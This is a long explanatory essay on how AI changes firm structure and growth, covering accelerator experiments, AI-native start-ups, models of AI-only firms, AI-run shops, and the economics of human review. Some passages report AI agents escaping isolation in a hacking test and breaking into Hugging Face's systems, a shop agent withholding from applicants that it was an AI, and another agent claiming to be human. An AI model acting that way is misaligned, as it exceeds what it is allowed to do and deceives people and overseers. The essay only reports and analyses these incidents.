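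In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) come closer to testing whether firms gain. In autumn 2025 they ran an online accelerator, a short training programme for young companies. Every firm got about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools, and three hours of technical training a week. The median firm had a team of four, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*.

The groups of founders differed in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The control group learned standard methods, such as how to describe their ideal customer and test an idea. The treated group, chosen at random, saw how other start-ups had reorganised their work around AI, with before-and-after diagrams of the process.

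One case was FazeShift, which helps companies collect unpaid invoices. In the usual eight-step process, a clerk moves data between a spreadsheet, accounting software, a bank's website and email. FazeShift's AI runs the whole sequence, and people handle only the exceptions. Another case was Gamma, which makes presentation software. One product manager there could release features alone that used to also need a designer, an engineer and a tester. The redesign also created new work, because Gamma had to develop tests of whether the AI's versions were better.

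| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44 percent more (8.8 against 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12 percent more |
| Gaining paying customers | 18 percent more likely (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment they expected to need | 39.5 percent less |
| Demand for staff | No change |

The customer figures imply that about 61 percent of control firms and 72 percent of treated firms gained paying customers. With roughly 257 firms in each group, a simple comparison gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 19 percentage points for the difference. The effect is probably real, but it could be modest or large.

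The revenue result deserves less confidence. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a few successful firms account for much of the difference. Suppose 90 out of 100 control firms earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $20,000 each. If only the top ten earned more, at $46,000 each, total revenue would be 1.9 times as high. The sums in the experiment could also be small. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a treated start-up that went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers.

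The researchers had also planned to treat revenue as a secondary outcome. Their trial registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists the main outcomes as the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the firm was still operating six months after the programme. The March 2026 paper came out before those six months had passed. The analysis covered 515 of the 585 enrolled firms.

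Founders reported their own progress in weekly surveys. According to *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post drafted with help from AI, reviewers checked each reported AI use and removed duplicates, but the study did not measure errors or work quality. A firm that replaced a part-time designer with AI might have completed more tasks but produced worse designs.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of redesigning jobs. According to the registration, the workshops encouraged founders to put AI into their products as well. Some treated firms may have earned more by selling a more attractive product rather than by producing it more efficiently.

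The firms in the control group were new and small, with no old departments to protect, and they had the same AI tools and technical training as the treated firms, but they found fewer uses for AI. Starting a company after the arrival of AI is therefore not enough to make it a company designed around AI. A few hours of examples made a measurable difference, which suggests that the missing knowledge could be taught quickly. The experiment did not include established firms. They could study the same examples, but applying them would be harder in a firm with hundreds of staff and settled routines.

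### Is the gain in the process or the product?

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compare start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. Their data cover companies from Y Combinator, an American start-up accelerator, and a wider group of venture-backed companies. The AI-native firms have 25 percent fewer staff, and their hierarchies are flatter by half a level of seniority. The proportions of managers and entry-level workers are each about 15 percent lower, and investors value the firms about the same as the other start-ups.

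The study distinguishes two ways AI could make a firm smaller. In the *process channel*, employees use AI to do their work. In the *product channel*, the company builds AI into what it sells. A design agency whose staff use AI still has to discuss, design and revise each client's presentation, whereas Gamma's customers type in a request and revise the result themselves. According to Buteau, who summarises the study, this lets about 30 employees serve millions of users.

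The product channel fits the data better. AI start-ups were 2.6 times as likely as others to name tools such as ChatGPT in job advertisements, but naming them did not predict a smaller or flatter firm. The largest differences were among service companies, where AI-native firms had about 70 percent fewer staff than the rest. This somewhat supports the LessWrong respondent's emphasis on new business models over AI assistants for existing roles.

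But job advertisements are a rough guide to how people work, since a firm can use ChatGPT every day without mentioning it in them. In the comparison of service firms, part of the 70 percent may come from selling software instead of labour, with or without AI, because software companies have long needed fewer people per customer than agencies. The Y Combinator firms also chose their own AI labels, which some may have adopted to attract investors.

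A flatter firm can still be limited by how many people each manager can supervise. Farach (2026) models this limit in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*. If coordinating one worker takes a tenth of a manager's time, she can lead a team of ten. If AI takes over the routine coordination but each worker still raises decisions that take 2 percent of the manager's time, her team can grow to fifty, but no larger, however much AI improves. Without such decisions, there would be no limit. Farach assumes this minimum demand on the manager's time and does not measure it.

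Farach also cites research by Ewens and Giroud on more than 3,100 listed American companies, which found that firms reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. Established firms can evidently change their structure too, even if they do not go as far as start-ups.

### Why had only three game studios reorganised fully?

The difference between old and new firms is clearest in interviews at 20 American and European game studios that all already used some AI. *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026) found that only three had organised their whole production around it, and all three had done so from their founding.

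Established studios began by giving staff a chatbot. They got stuck when they tried to automate work that involved several teams, because much of the procedure had never been written down and some employees were reluctant to help document it. The three new studios had kept their designs and procedures in plain text files from the start, so an AI system could use them directly. They relied on small teams of generalists, and one had only five technical staff.

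| Work | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Playable prototype | 4 months | 4 weeks |
| Review by testers | Weeks | 1 day |
| Thirty icons | Weeks | Same day |

On some individual tasks, the new studios have the order-of-magnitude lead that Ahmed attributes to them, but the prototype, which combines many tasks, took about a quarter of the time. These figures come from people in the industry, not from a comparison of similar games. Interviews also leave out any AI-first studio that has already closed, so we can't use them to estimate how often the approach fails.

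Older studios made more progress when individuals took on work that another team used to do. One product manager began writing database queries with AI instead of asking data specialists. At first 70 to 80 percent of the queries failed, but over several months of adding to shared notes, the manager cut the failure rate to 5 percent. In terms of the chain model, the studio removed a handoff by moving the boundary of one job, without having to redesign the company first.

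This may be more realistic for incumbents than a complete redesign. It would preserve more of the working practices whose loss hurt older plants in the Census study by McElheran and colleagues. But each employee can move only the boundaries within their reach, and none of the 17 other studios had yet turned such changes into a fully reorganised process.

### What happened to start-ups as a whole?

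Studies of AI-native firms mostly cover companies that chose to build around AI. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) follows a much broader group of 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. These firms were young when ChatGPT appeared, but their founders had not designed them around it.

The researchers used each firm's mix of occupations just before ChatGPT's release to estimate what share of its tasks generative AI could affect, then compared firms with higher and lower shares. Within two quarters, employment had fallen by 8 percent at a start-up where AI could affect every task, but the average share among start-ups was only 31 percent. If the effect is proportional, employment at two firms whose shares are 10 percentage points apart would differ by less than 1 percent.

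Most of the cuts fell on junior staff and people who carried out plans rather than made them. More exposed firms were also 20 percent more likely than before to reach the top quarter for total sales and for sales per employee, and 21 percent more likely to raise venture capital. Their code contributions rose by 64 percent, but the GitHub study showed that little of such an increase may reach users.

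The technology industry went through a period of layoffs shortly after ChatGPT's release, which could distort the comparison. But Gupta and colleagues found similar effects when they left out technology companies, or states such as California and New York, so a slump confined to technology is unlikely to explain all of these effects.

Founders with a coding or computer science background cut the most staff, but in the accelerator experiment, technical founders gained no more than others. Both results can be right, because the experiment gave every founder technical training, while the older start-ups had to find their own.

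AI also appears to have encouraged people to start companies. Markets more exposed to AI had 6 percent more start-ups, while the average start-up became 4 percent smaller. Jobs at the new firms roughly made up for those lost at existing ones, so total employment hardly changed. AI may have spread about the same number of workers across more firms and increased the share of workers in senior roles.

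Start-ups like these are still a tiny part of the economy. The average firm in the panel had annual sales of about $700,000, so all 94,789 together sold about $65 billion, equivalent to roughly 0.2 percent of American GDP. Even if they all doubled their sales without taking customers from rivals, the effect on national growth would be barely noticeable.

### Has any start-up overtaken a much larger rival?

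None of these studies found the kind of start-up that the critics on LessWrong had asked for, which would do five years' work in one. The game prototypes come closest, but making a prototype in a quarter of the usual time is a much smaller gain than finishing a whole game in a fifth of the time. In the accelerator, the treated firms completed only 12 percent more tasks than the others.

Cursor, an AI coding tool, is a stronger example of rapid growth. Anysphere, the company behind it, announced in November 2025 that annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, less than three years after the tool's launch. It had about 300 employees and was competing with Microsoft. The company's figures are unaudited, but they are good evidence that a young AI company can grow very quickly against a much larger competitor.

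Cursor's sales figures do not show that a redesigned firm can make ordinary products much faster. Cursor sells AI, so its sales partly reflect demand for AI itself. Much of its revenue also goes to the developers of the models it uses. GDP counts only the value a company adds to what it buys, so revenue per employee overstates how much Cursor's staff produce.

Lemonade, the insurer mentioned in the LessWrong discussion, is a better test because it sells something that existed long before AI. Its accounts show that annual premiums on its policies rose by about half between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, to $944 million. Over the same period, its staff fell by about a tenth, from nearly 1,400 to just over 1,200. Premiums per employee therefore rose by about two-thirds, though higher insurance prices account for part of this.

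But Lemonade did not overtake its rivals. In 2024, nine years after its founding, it lost about $200 million. Its premiums grew by 26 percent that year. Those of Progressive, one of the rivals over which Schreiber claimed a ten-year lead, grew by 21 percent to about $74 billion, an increase about thirteen times Lemonade's total premiums. At 26 percent a year, Lemonade would need until about 2043 to reach Progressive's 2024 size. Regulators and the need to hold capital against claims also limit how fast an insurer can expand, even if it has better software.

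High revenue per employee does not necessarily mean high growth in total output. Suppose a firm with 100 employees loses all its customers to a firm with ten, which charges the same prices. Revenue per employee has risen tenfold, but the customers are buying no more than before. Total output rises only if the other 90 people find productive work elsewhere, or if cheaper production leads to lower prices and more sales. Finding other work can take time. About half of the people who left exposed start-ups in the panel took around six months longer to find another job, and many ended up in lower-paid ones.

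The figures for AI-native firms allow a rough estimate of what redesign might add to growth if it spread. If every firm could produce the same output with 25 percent fewer people, and everyone released found equally productive work, output per worker would rise by a third. Over ten years, that would add almost 3 percentage points a year to American growth, bringing it to about 5 percent. The estimate is generous because it uses investors' valuations as a measure of output and assumes that hospitals and builders could copy software start-ups.

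The extra growth would also end once firms had finished reorganising. To reach and sustain Besiroglu's 20 percent, firms would have to keep finding new redesigns that saved as much as the last. Better AI could make some of these possible, as it does in the chain model. But even with perfect AI, the cost in the two-step example stops falling at 2, because someone still spends an hour checking each result.

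## Would AI-only firms displace human firms gradually or suddenly?

An AI-only firm, in which AI agents do all the production, would not have to pay for that hour of checking or wait for it. Such firms exist mostly in theory so far, and economists have only begun to model how they would compete with firms that employ people.

### What could a firm without people do?

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. He developed the essay with Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. He thinks people who ask how clever each AI will be overlook the advantages AI systems would have as a group.

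The main advantage of AI-only firms is that they could copy their staff and culture, which human firms can't do. A company with one outstanding AI engineer could run a million copies of it, and could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. Copies of a single chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and handle every negotiation. None of them would put a career ahead of the company's interests, and they could pool what they learned. A successful company could even copy itself into another industry.

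Patel does not conclude that one firm would take over the economy. A very large firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and he expects profits and losses to keep correcting them. He also sees a new problem in having shareholders, who would know no more than they do today, supervise an AI chief executive that knows everything about the company. He was only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how AI-only firms would work.

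### Why does coordination matter as well as skill?

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all of Google DeepMind, turn some of these ideas into a mathematical model in *Organizing Intelligence*. In the model, every worker, human or AI, has a level of competence and a level of coordination. Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

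Their main example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers with the opposite scores, and two coordinators, who are poor at both. Firms need both skills, so the weaker one counts for more. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5. An AI system that scores 4 at both skills is therefore more than twice as competent as any of these people alone, but less competent than that team.

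In a firm of *m* workers with average coordination *c*,

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last term is the cost of having more colleagues to deal with. When *c* is below one, this term shrinks as the firm grows, so output per worker eventually falls. It peaks at a best size of

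m* = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their firm's output per worker is highest at 6 workers. At 0.97, the coordinators' own level, the best size is about 57. At 1 or above, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Doubling competence would double the firm's output but leave its best size unchanged, because competence does not appear in the formula for that size.

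Imas and colleagues concede that the formula in their example is a little ad hoc. Their general results need weaker assumptions, but the example's numbers depend on this formula and on the scores they chose.

### How do the coders and writers lose their jobs?

In the model, people lose jobs gradually in one case and suddenly in another. In both cases, running one copy of the AI costs 1, and no one will work for less than 1.

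In the gradual case, people and AI work in the same firm. AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI competence rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm starts with 11 members, of whom 4.58 are human coders and writers (the model allows fractions) and the rest are AI. The people raise the firm's competence but lower its coordination. As the AI becomes more competent, the people add less, and the firm gradually replaces them. It employs 2.39 of them when AI competence reaches 3.15 and none at about 3.30.

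In the sudden case, AI competence stays at 4 while AI coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. Human teams of six produce 13.8 per worker throughout. The formulas give the following figures for AI-only firms.

| AI coordination | Best size of an AI-only firm | Output per copy | Compared with a human team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 11% lower |
| 0.85 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 0.5% lower |
| 0.86 | 11.5 | 14.1 | 2% higher |
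| 0.90 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 14% higher |
| 0.95 | 34 | 18.3 | 33% higher |
| 1.00 | No limit | Approaches 23.0 | Up to 67% higher |

In the model, all twelve coders and writers have jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.852. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human ones, and employment drops to zero. At that point, the AI is still less competent than a human team and worse at coordinating than the human coordinators. The warning sign is pay, which falls from 1.14 to 1 as AI coordination rises from 0.80 to the threshold, while employment stays at twelve.

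Whether the change is gradual depends on how well people and AI work together. If mixed teams outperform both all-human and all-AI ones, firms mix their staff and gradually reduce the human share. If mixing makes teams worse, people and AI end up in separate firms, and the human firms close when they can no longer compete. An economy can also move from the first case to the second. In one of the paper's examples, better AI coordination makes mixing less worthwhile, so unemployment could rise slowly and then jump.

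The gradual case matches the substitution route, because the firm survives and AI takes over jobs inside it. The sudden case matches the reorganisation route, because coders' employers lose their customers to firms designed to work without people, rather than replacing the coders with AI systems. The match is loose, because the model does not describe work processes or distinguish old firms from new ones. Its equations would treat an old company that dismissed all its staff the same as a start-up that never had any.

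"Gradual" and "sudden" refer to changes in AI ability, not to time. The gradual case needs only a 10 percent rise in competence, which might take AI developers a few months. It begins after AI has driven human-only firms out of the same market, so fewer than five of the twelve people still have jobs at the start.

Jobs could also disappear suddenly without a sudden rise in growth. At the threshold, AI-only and human firms produce at the same cost, so replacing one with the other adds almost nothing to output. The gains come afterwards, as firms run more copies and the copies improve. If AI coordination rises from the threshold to 1, output per copy grows by about two-thirds, a large gain but explosive only if it happens within a few years. Above 1, output per copy grows without limit if the market is large enough, and one AI firm ends up supplying nearly the whole market.

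### Which assumptions make the change sudden?

Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They add that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single giant firm. Several of these obstacles would also affect how quickly smaller AI-only firms could replace human ones.

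The sudden drop depends heavily on free entry. In the model, a cheaper way of organising the industry replaces the old one at once, and no one needs time to win customers, sign leases or get a licence. If AI-only firms could take over just a tenth of the market each year, the twelve jobs would disappear over a decade.

This result depends just as much on an unlimited supply of AI, which lets firms in the model run any number of copies without pushing up the price. If computer chips were scarce, AI-only firms would bid against one another for them. At a coordination level of 0.86, a price rise of about 2 percent would make human teams competitive again. People would then lose their jobs only as fast as suppliers could open new data centres.

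An oversight cost would delay the drop but not make it more gradual. If supervising each copy added 10 percent to its cost, AI-only firms would need a coordination of about 0.89 instead of 0.85 to undercut human teams, but they would still displace all twelve people at once. A law requiring a person in every firm would rule out AI-only firms, though it might not save many jobs.

The twelve people also lose their jobs together because their teams are identical in the model. A team that was 20% more productive than the others would survive until AI coordination reached about 0.92. Real firms differ widely in productivity, so even with free entry and plentiful chips, the job losses would probably come in stages.

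Finally, the same technology can cause either mass unemployment or very low wages, depending on the lowest pay people would accept given what they could live on without the work. In the paper's other calculations, that minimum is 0.25 instead of 1. All twelve coders and writers then keep their jobs even when the AI is better than everyone at everything, because they can still serve a market too small for a giant firm to benefit from its size. But their pay falls from 4.15 before AI to 0.27.

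AI-only firms have a cost advantage because they can copy their AI cheaply and it coordinates well. This advantage leads to sudden job losses when firms can enter the market freely, computing power is unlimited and human teams are identical. These conditions are unrealistic, but least so for work sold online, where a new supplier needs no premises and customers can switch quickly.

In *Transformative AI and Firms*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs focus more on the obstacles to reorganisation. They ask how firms would operate if anyone could use AI more capable than people in most intellectual fields. They picture a firm as a network of paths from inputs to a finished product. Changing the paths is expensive, especially in a firm with many steps that depend on one another, which gives new firms an opportunity.

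But AI might also favour large incumbents, which may find it easier to get computing power and build relationships with AI developers. A founder who ran a company alone with AI agents could face competition from anyone else using the same AI. That competition would lower prices for customers, but the founder might not make much money.

Chatterji and colleagues also suggest that reorganisation could happen faster than it did with earlier technologies if AI agents can build their own knowledge of how to work together. They present these ideas as research questions and do not estimate which kind of firm would win. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper was published, though OpenAI did not support the work.

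### How well do AI agents work together today?

Patel expects copies of an AI to communicate with almost no misunderstanding. Current systems are far from that. Cemri and colleagues (2025), cited by Imas and colleagues, found that teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks. The agents worked at cross purposes, lost information in handoffs or failed to check results properly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents reduced performance by 39 to 70 percent on tasks that required step-by-step planning. Without central coordination, groups of agents amplified early errors up to 17.2 times.

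These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer evidence is consistent with them. Toby Ord's experiments (2026) imply that ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much output (a scaling exponent between 0.48 and 0.68). In September 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to agents working together and the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. Training agents as a team is also difficult, because they easily settle into working separately.

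Ord's range is well below the example's threshold of 0.85, and under the example's formula it would put the best size of an AI-only firm at between two and five copies. We can infer little from this comparison about how far away real AI-only firms are, because Imas and colleagues chose the human scores for illustration and did not estimate them from data. Ord's estimate also leaves out the value of finishing sooner, a common reason to use many agents. Imas and colleagues recommend testing how output changes as the number of identical copies grows, with the same computing power for each copy. Locating a real threshold would also require measuring human teams on the same scale.

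In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown of coordination, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how the test would be graded instead of simply doing their assigned tasks. Yet hundreds of agents organised a joint operation, though nobody had designed a way for them to do so. A firm would need agents that can both coordinate and be controlled, and the incident may be better evidence that developers could not control the agents than that the agents could not coordinate.

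### What happened when AI ran a shop?

The best-known trials of AI-run businesses come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI agents real money and premises to see where they fail. The newest results come from a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales most days. On many of those days, running the AI model alone costs at least as much as the café's revenue.

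Early coverage gave a very different impression. In May, the trade publication PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Curiosity may have brought in many of the first customers. Willison (2026) reports that the agent was already making expensive mistakes, and that the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches.

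Andon Labs had opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, a few weeks earlier. An agent called Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, as Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports. Luna chose the products and prices, dealt with suppliers and hired two people. The employees greeted customers and restocked the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

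The shop has lost money too. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, a trade blog post, put its early revenue at $2,000. The Ukrainian site bzh.life, in *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, cited Bloomberg figures showing an early loss of about $13,000. The agent calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, and rent accounts for half of that. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

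People did more than serve customers. Andon Labs helped with the lease and permits, and it formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The agent forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. It also did not initially tell job applicants that their boss would be an AI system. In August it decided to fire an employee, according to Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026).

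How much the agent does without help is uncertain. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post the agent wrote, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. It also mentions a human board that the agent consults when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and a full log of its decisions would be much better.

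Earlier trials used vending machines, which need less human help. At Anthropic's office in San Francisco, an agent called Claudius lost money at first, let employees talk it into steep discounts, and claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the agent running another machine into giving away all its stock. Imas and colleagues conclude that AI-run shops get worse over long periods unless developers add a lot of supporting software. They base this on Anthropic's reports and on a simulated vending business built by the founders of Andon Labs.

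None of these trials included a similar shop with a human manager. A boutique that pays $250 a day in rent might fail under any manager, and the founders of Andon Labs did not expect theirs to make much money. The San Francisco shop also opened with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model at the time. The mistakes are more informative than the losses, because few café managers would order eggs they had no way to cook. Axel Backlund, one of the founders, thinks the agent can do each individual task but may lack a strategic element that a profitable shop needs.

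That would be a shortage of competence in the model's terms. A single agent ran each shop, so the trials provide almost no evidence of how well copies of an AI could work together. They are also a poor guide to online work, where an AI-only firm would need no baristas or landlord.

Some online work may already be following the sudden path. Imas and colleagues cite studies finding that the number of jobs on freelance platforms and freelancers' earnings from them fell after generative AI arrived, while the remaining jobs became more complex. They interpret this as AI displacing one-person firms, whose work depends least on coordination. But much of the displacement may have come from customers using AI directly rather than from AI-only firms. For example, someone who gets a translation from a chatbot no longer needs to hire a translator.

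## Will human oversight remain a bottleneck?

Whether a firm could manage without human reviewers depends on what the reviewers do. A bank employee who approves loans that an AI system recommends may be catching errors, such as a misread income. Her signature may also give the bank, or a court, someone to hold responsible if a loan goes wrong. And she may be deciding what the bank wants, such as whether to lend less to property developers this year.

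Better models reduce the need to catch errors, but an injured customer still needs someone to sue, so someone will have to be responsible however good the models become. This doesn't have to slow anything down, because a company can accept liability for a million AI decisions in one contract without anyone reading them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the airline was liable whether or not an employee had seen the answer. Responsibility becomes a bottleneck only where a law, an insurer or a customer requires a person to look at each case.

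It is harder to say whether deciding what is wanted will remain a bottleneck. AI may learn to predict most of a manager's choices, and standing instructions can cover many cases. But an owner who wants to keep choosing will cause some delay however good the predictions get. In Farach's model, the decisions that workers still bring to a manager similarly limit the size of the manager's team.

### Why might checking become the scarce input?

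Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will limit growth once AI can do most work cheaply. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty / computing power

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a start-up investment. The whole delay counts as a burden because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it. Experience reduces the burden because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it.

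If computing power grows tenfold, a task that cost $100 to automate costs $10, but the cost of verifying it stays the same. Firms automate a task once AI is cheaper than a human worker, but some of those tasks are too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "runaway risk zone", which grows as computing gets cheaper.

Their measure of the damage, X_A, is

X_A = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of AI work

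Alignment here is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the AI's behaviour matches what people intended. With 1,000 units of AI work, an alignment of 0.9 and a verified share of 60 percent, X_A is 40. If AI work rises tenfold and the verified share falls to 20 percent while alignment stays the same, X_A rises twentyfold, to 800. An example of X_A would be software that passes every test but contains a security hole. It looks like useful output and uses real resources, but the loss appears only later.

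Automation may also reduce the supply of people who can check AI's work well. In the simplest version of the model, experience comes from doing the work or from simulated practice. If hands-on work falls by half and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by half and the cost of verifying doubles. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. But firms may respond before the shortage becomes severe. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that IBM ran short of experienced staff some years after cutting entry-level hiring and is now recruiting more young people.

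Part of the predicted shortage of human oversight comes from how the model defines its terms. In Catalini and colleagues' equations, only verified AI work adds to output, so a correct translation counts for nothing until someone has checked it. The software company that He and colleagues studied let many more code changes skip human review, and its developers did not reverse a larger share of them. Catalini and colleagues also reclassify a check as ordinary production once a machine can do it. The remaining checks are therefore, by definition, ones that machines cannot do, and the model cannot be used to predict how many there will be.

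### Would one percent of human checking stop growth?

Drawing on Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links, Catalini and colleagues claim that even if AI automated 99 percent of the work, an essential 1 percent of human oversight would hold back explosive growth. Their own production function does not imply this, because it combines human judgement and routine work with an elasticity of substitution of one. If the two had equal weights, a hundredfold increase in verified AI work would raise the combined labour input about tenfold, and further increases would keep raising it. The equations also do not require people to spend more time checking as AI does more of a task they can verify.

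Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a ceiling on output. If human oversight accounts for 1 percent of spending and everything else becomes free, output could rise to about seven times its old level at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, and to a hundred times at 0.5. A sevenfold rise over ten years would mean growth of about 22 percent a year, slightly above Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, so oversight at that share would not by itself prevent a takeoff. The ceiling would be far higher if people who had lost other jobs could become competent reviewers.

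The danger for growth is therefore that people will have to check a much larger share of work. That share depends on how often firms find checking worthwhile.

### When does a firm gain by skipping review?

Suppose a repair company uses AI to diagnose broken freezers from restaurants' descriptions. A wrong diagnosis costs the company $50 for a second visit. A human review costs $3, including the cost of the delay, and catches 80 percent of errors. Review pays when

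error rate × share of errors caught × cost per error > cost of review

If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, a review saves the company an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $50, or 80 cents. The company does better to skip the review and pay for the extra visits. But a restaurant that waits for a second visit also loses $500 worth of food, which the company does not pay for.

| AI error rate | Saving to the company per review | Saving including the restaurant's food | Company's choice | Best choice overall |
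|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $4.00 | $44.00 | Review | Review |
| 2 percent | $0.80 | $8.80 | Skip | Review |
| 0.5 percent | $0.20 | $2.20 | Skip | Skip |

At error rates between about 0.7 and 7.5 percent, the company saves money by skipping reviews, even though they would save the company and restaurants together more than they cost. If restaurants could claim for the lost food, the company would keep reviewing until the error rate fell to about 0.7 percent. If an error cost the company $5,000, the same $3 review would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.075 percent. As models improve, firms should therefore stop reviewing work where mistakes are cheap long before work where they are expensive.

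The example assumes that reviewers keep catching 80 percent of errors as errors become rare. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School expect reviewers to become harder and more expensive to motivate, Knowledge at Wharton reports. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that when reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

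Suppose careful review takes effort worth $2 and catches 80 percent of errors, while careless review catches none. The reviewer gets a bonus whenever the result is correct, so careful review improves her chance of a bonus only when the AI has made a mistake. To make careful review worth her effort, the bonus must be at least $25 if the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and $2,500 if it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. The firm has to pay this bonus on nearly every case, because nearly every result is correct.

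Planting known errors would get around this. If 5 percent of cases contained planted errors, a $50 bonus for each one found would make careful checking worthwhile, at an average cost of $2 a case, however good the AI became. Making checks easier also helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Nearly all of that evidence, however, predates AI agents that work for long periods.

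### Can samples or insurance replace review?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends using software to send the riskiest cases to a named person. Suppose the riskiest tenth of freezer diagnoses contains 70 percent of the errors. At an overall error rate of 2 percent, reviewing only that tenth costs 30 cents and saves the company 56 cents, averaged over all diagnoses. Reviewing that tenth is worthwhile even though reviewing everything is not, and it cuts the reviewers' work by nine-tenths.

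Reviewing a random 5 percent of diagnoses would catch only 4 percent of the errors, but the company would learn how often its AI is wrong, which it needs to know to decide how much to review. Without random reviews, it might not find out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

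Sampling is a poor way to catch rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 causes $10 million of damage, the average cost is $100 per decision, yet a sample of 5,000 decisions has a 95 percent chance of containing no such case.

Insurance could cover rare losses and put responsibility on a company with the money to pay. Catalini and colleagues expect AI suppliers to compete on how much of their systems' work they will guarantee. But an insurer still has to estimate how often the AI will fail. Thousands of customers may also use the same model, so one flaw could lead them all to file claims at once. An insurer worried about that might require the reviews that the firm had hoped to drop. Their paper proposes these guarantees but does not measure how much review insurance would replace.

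### Can AI check AI?

Checking work requires no human judgement when a mechanical test can settle whether it is right. For example, a computer can check each step of a formal mathematical proof, which is far easier than finding the proof. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification" and contrast it with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make long before anyone had established its side effects. Software falls between the two, because a test finds only the faults its author thought to look for.

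Where no such test exists, a firm can ask a second AI system to check the first. This works well if the two make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with a trusted answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time.

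The average correlation between these judges' errors was 0.56. If two judges with that correlation were each wrong 8 percent of the time, both would be wrong in about 4.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were independent. The second judge would miss about 60 percent of the first one's errors, instead of 8 percent.

Adding judges helps little. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries as much information as

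n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

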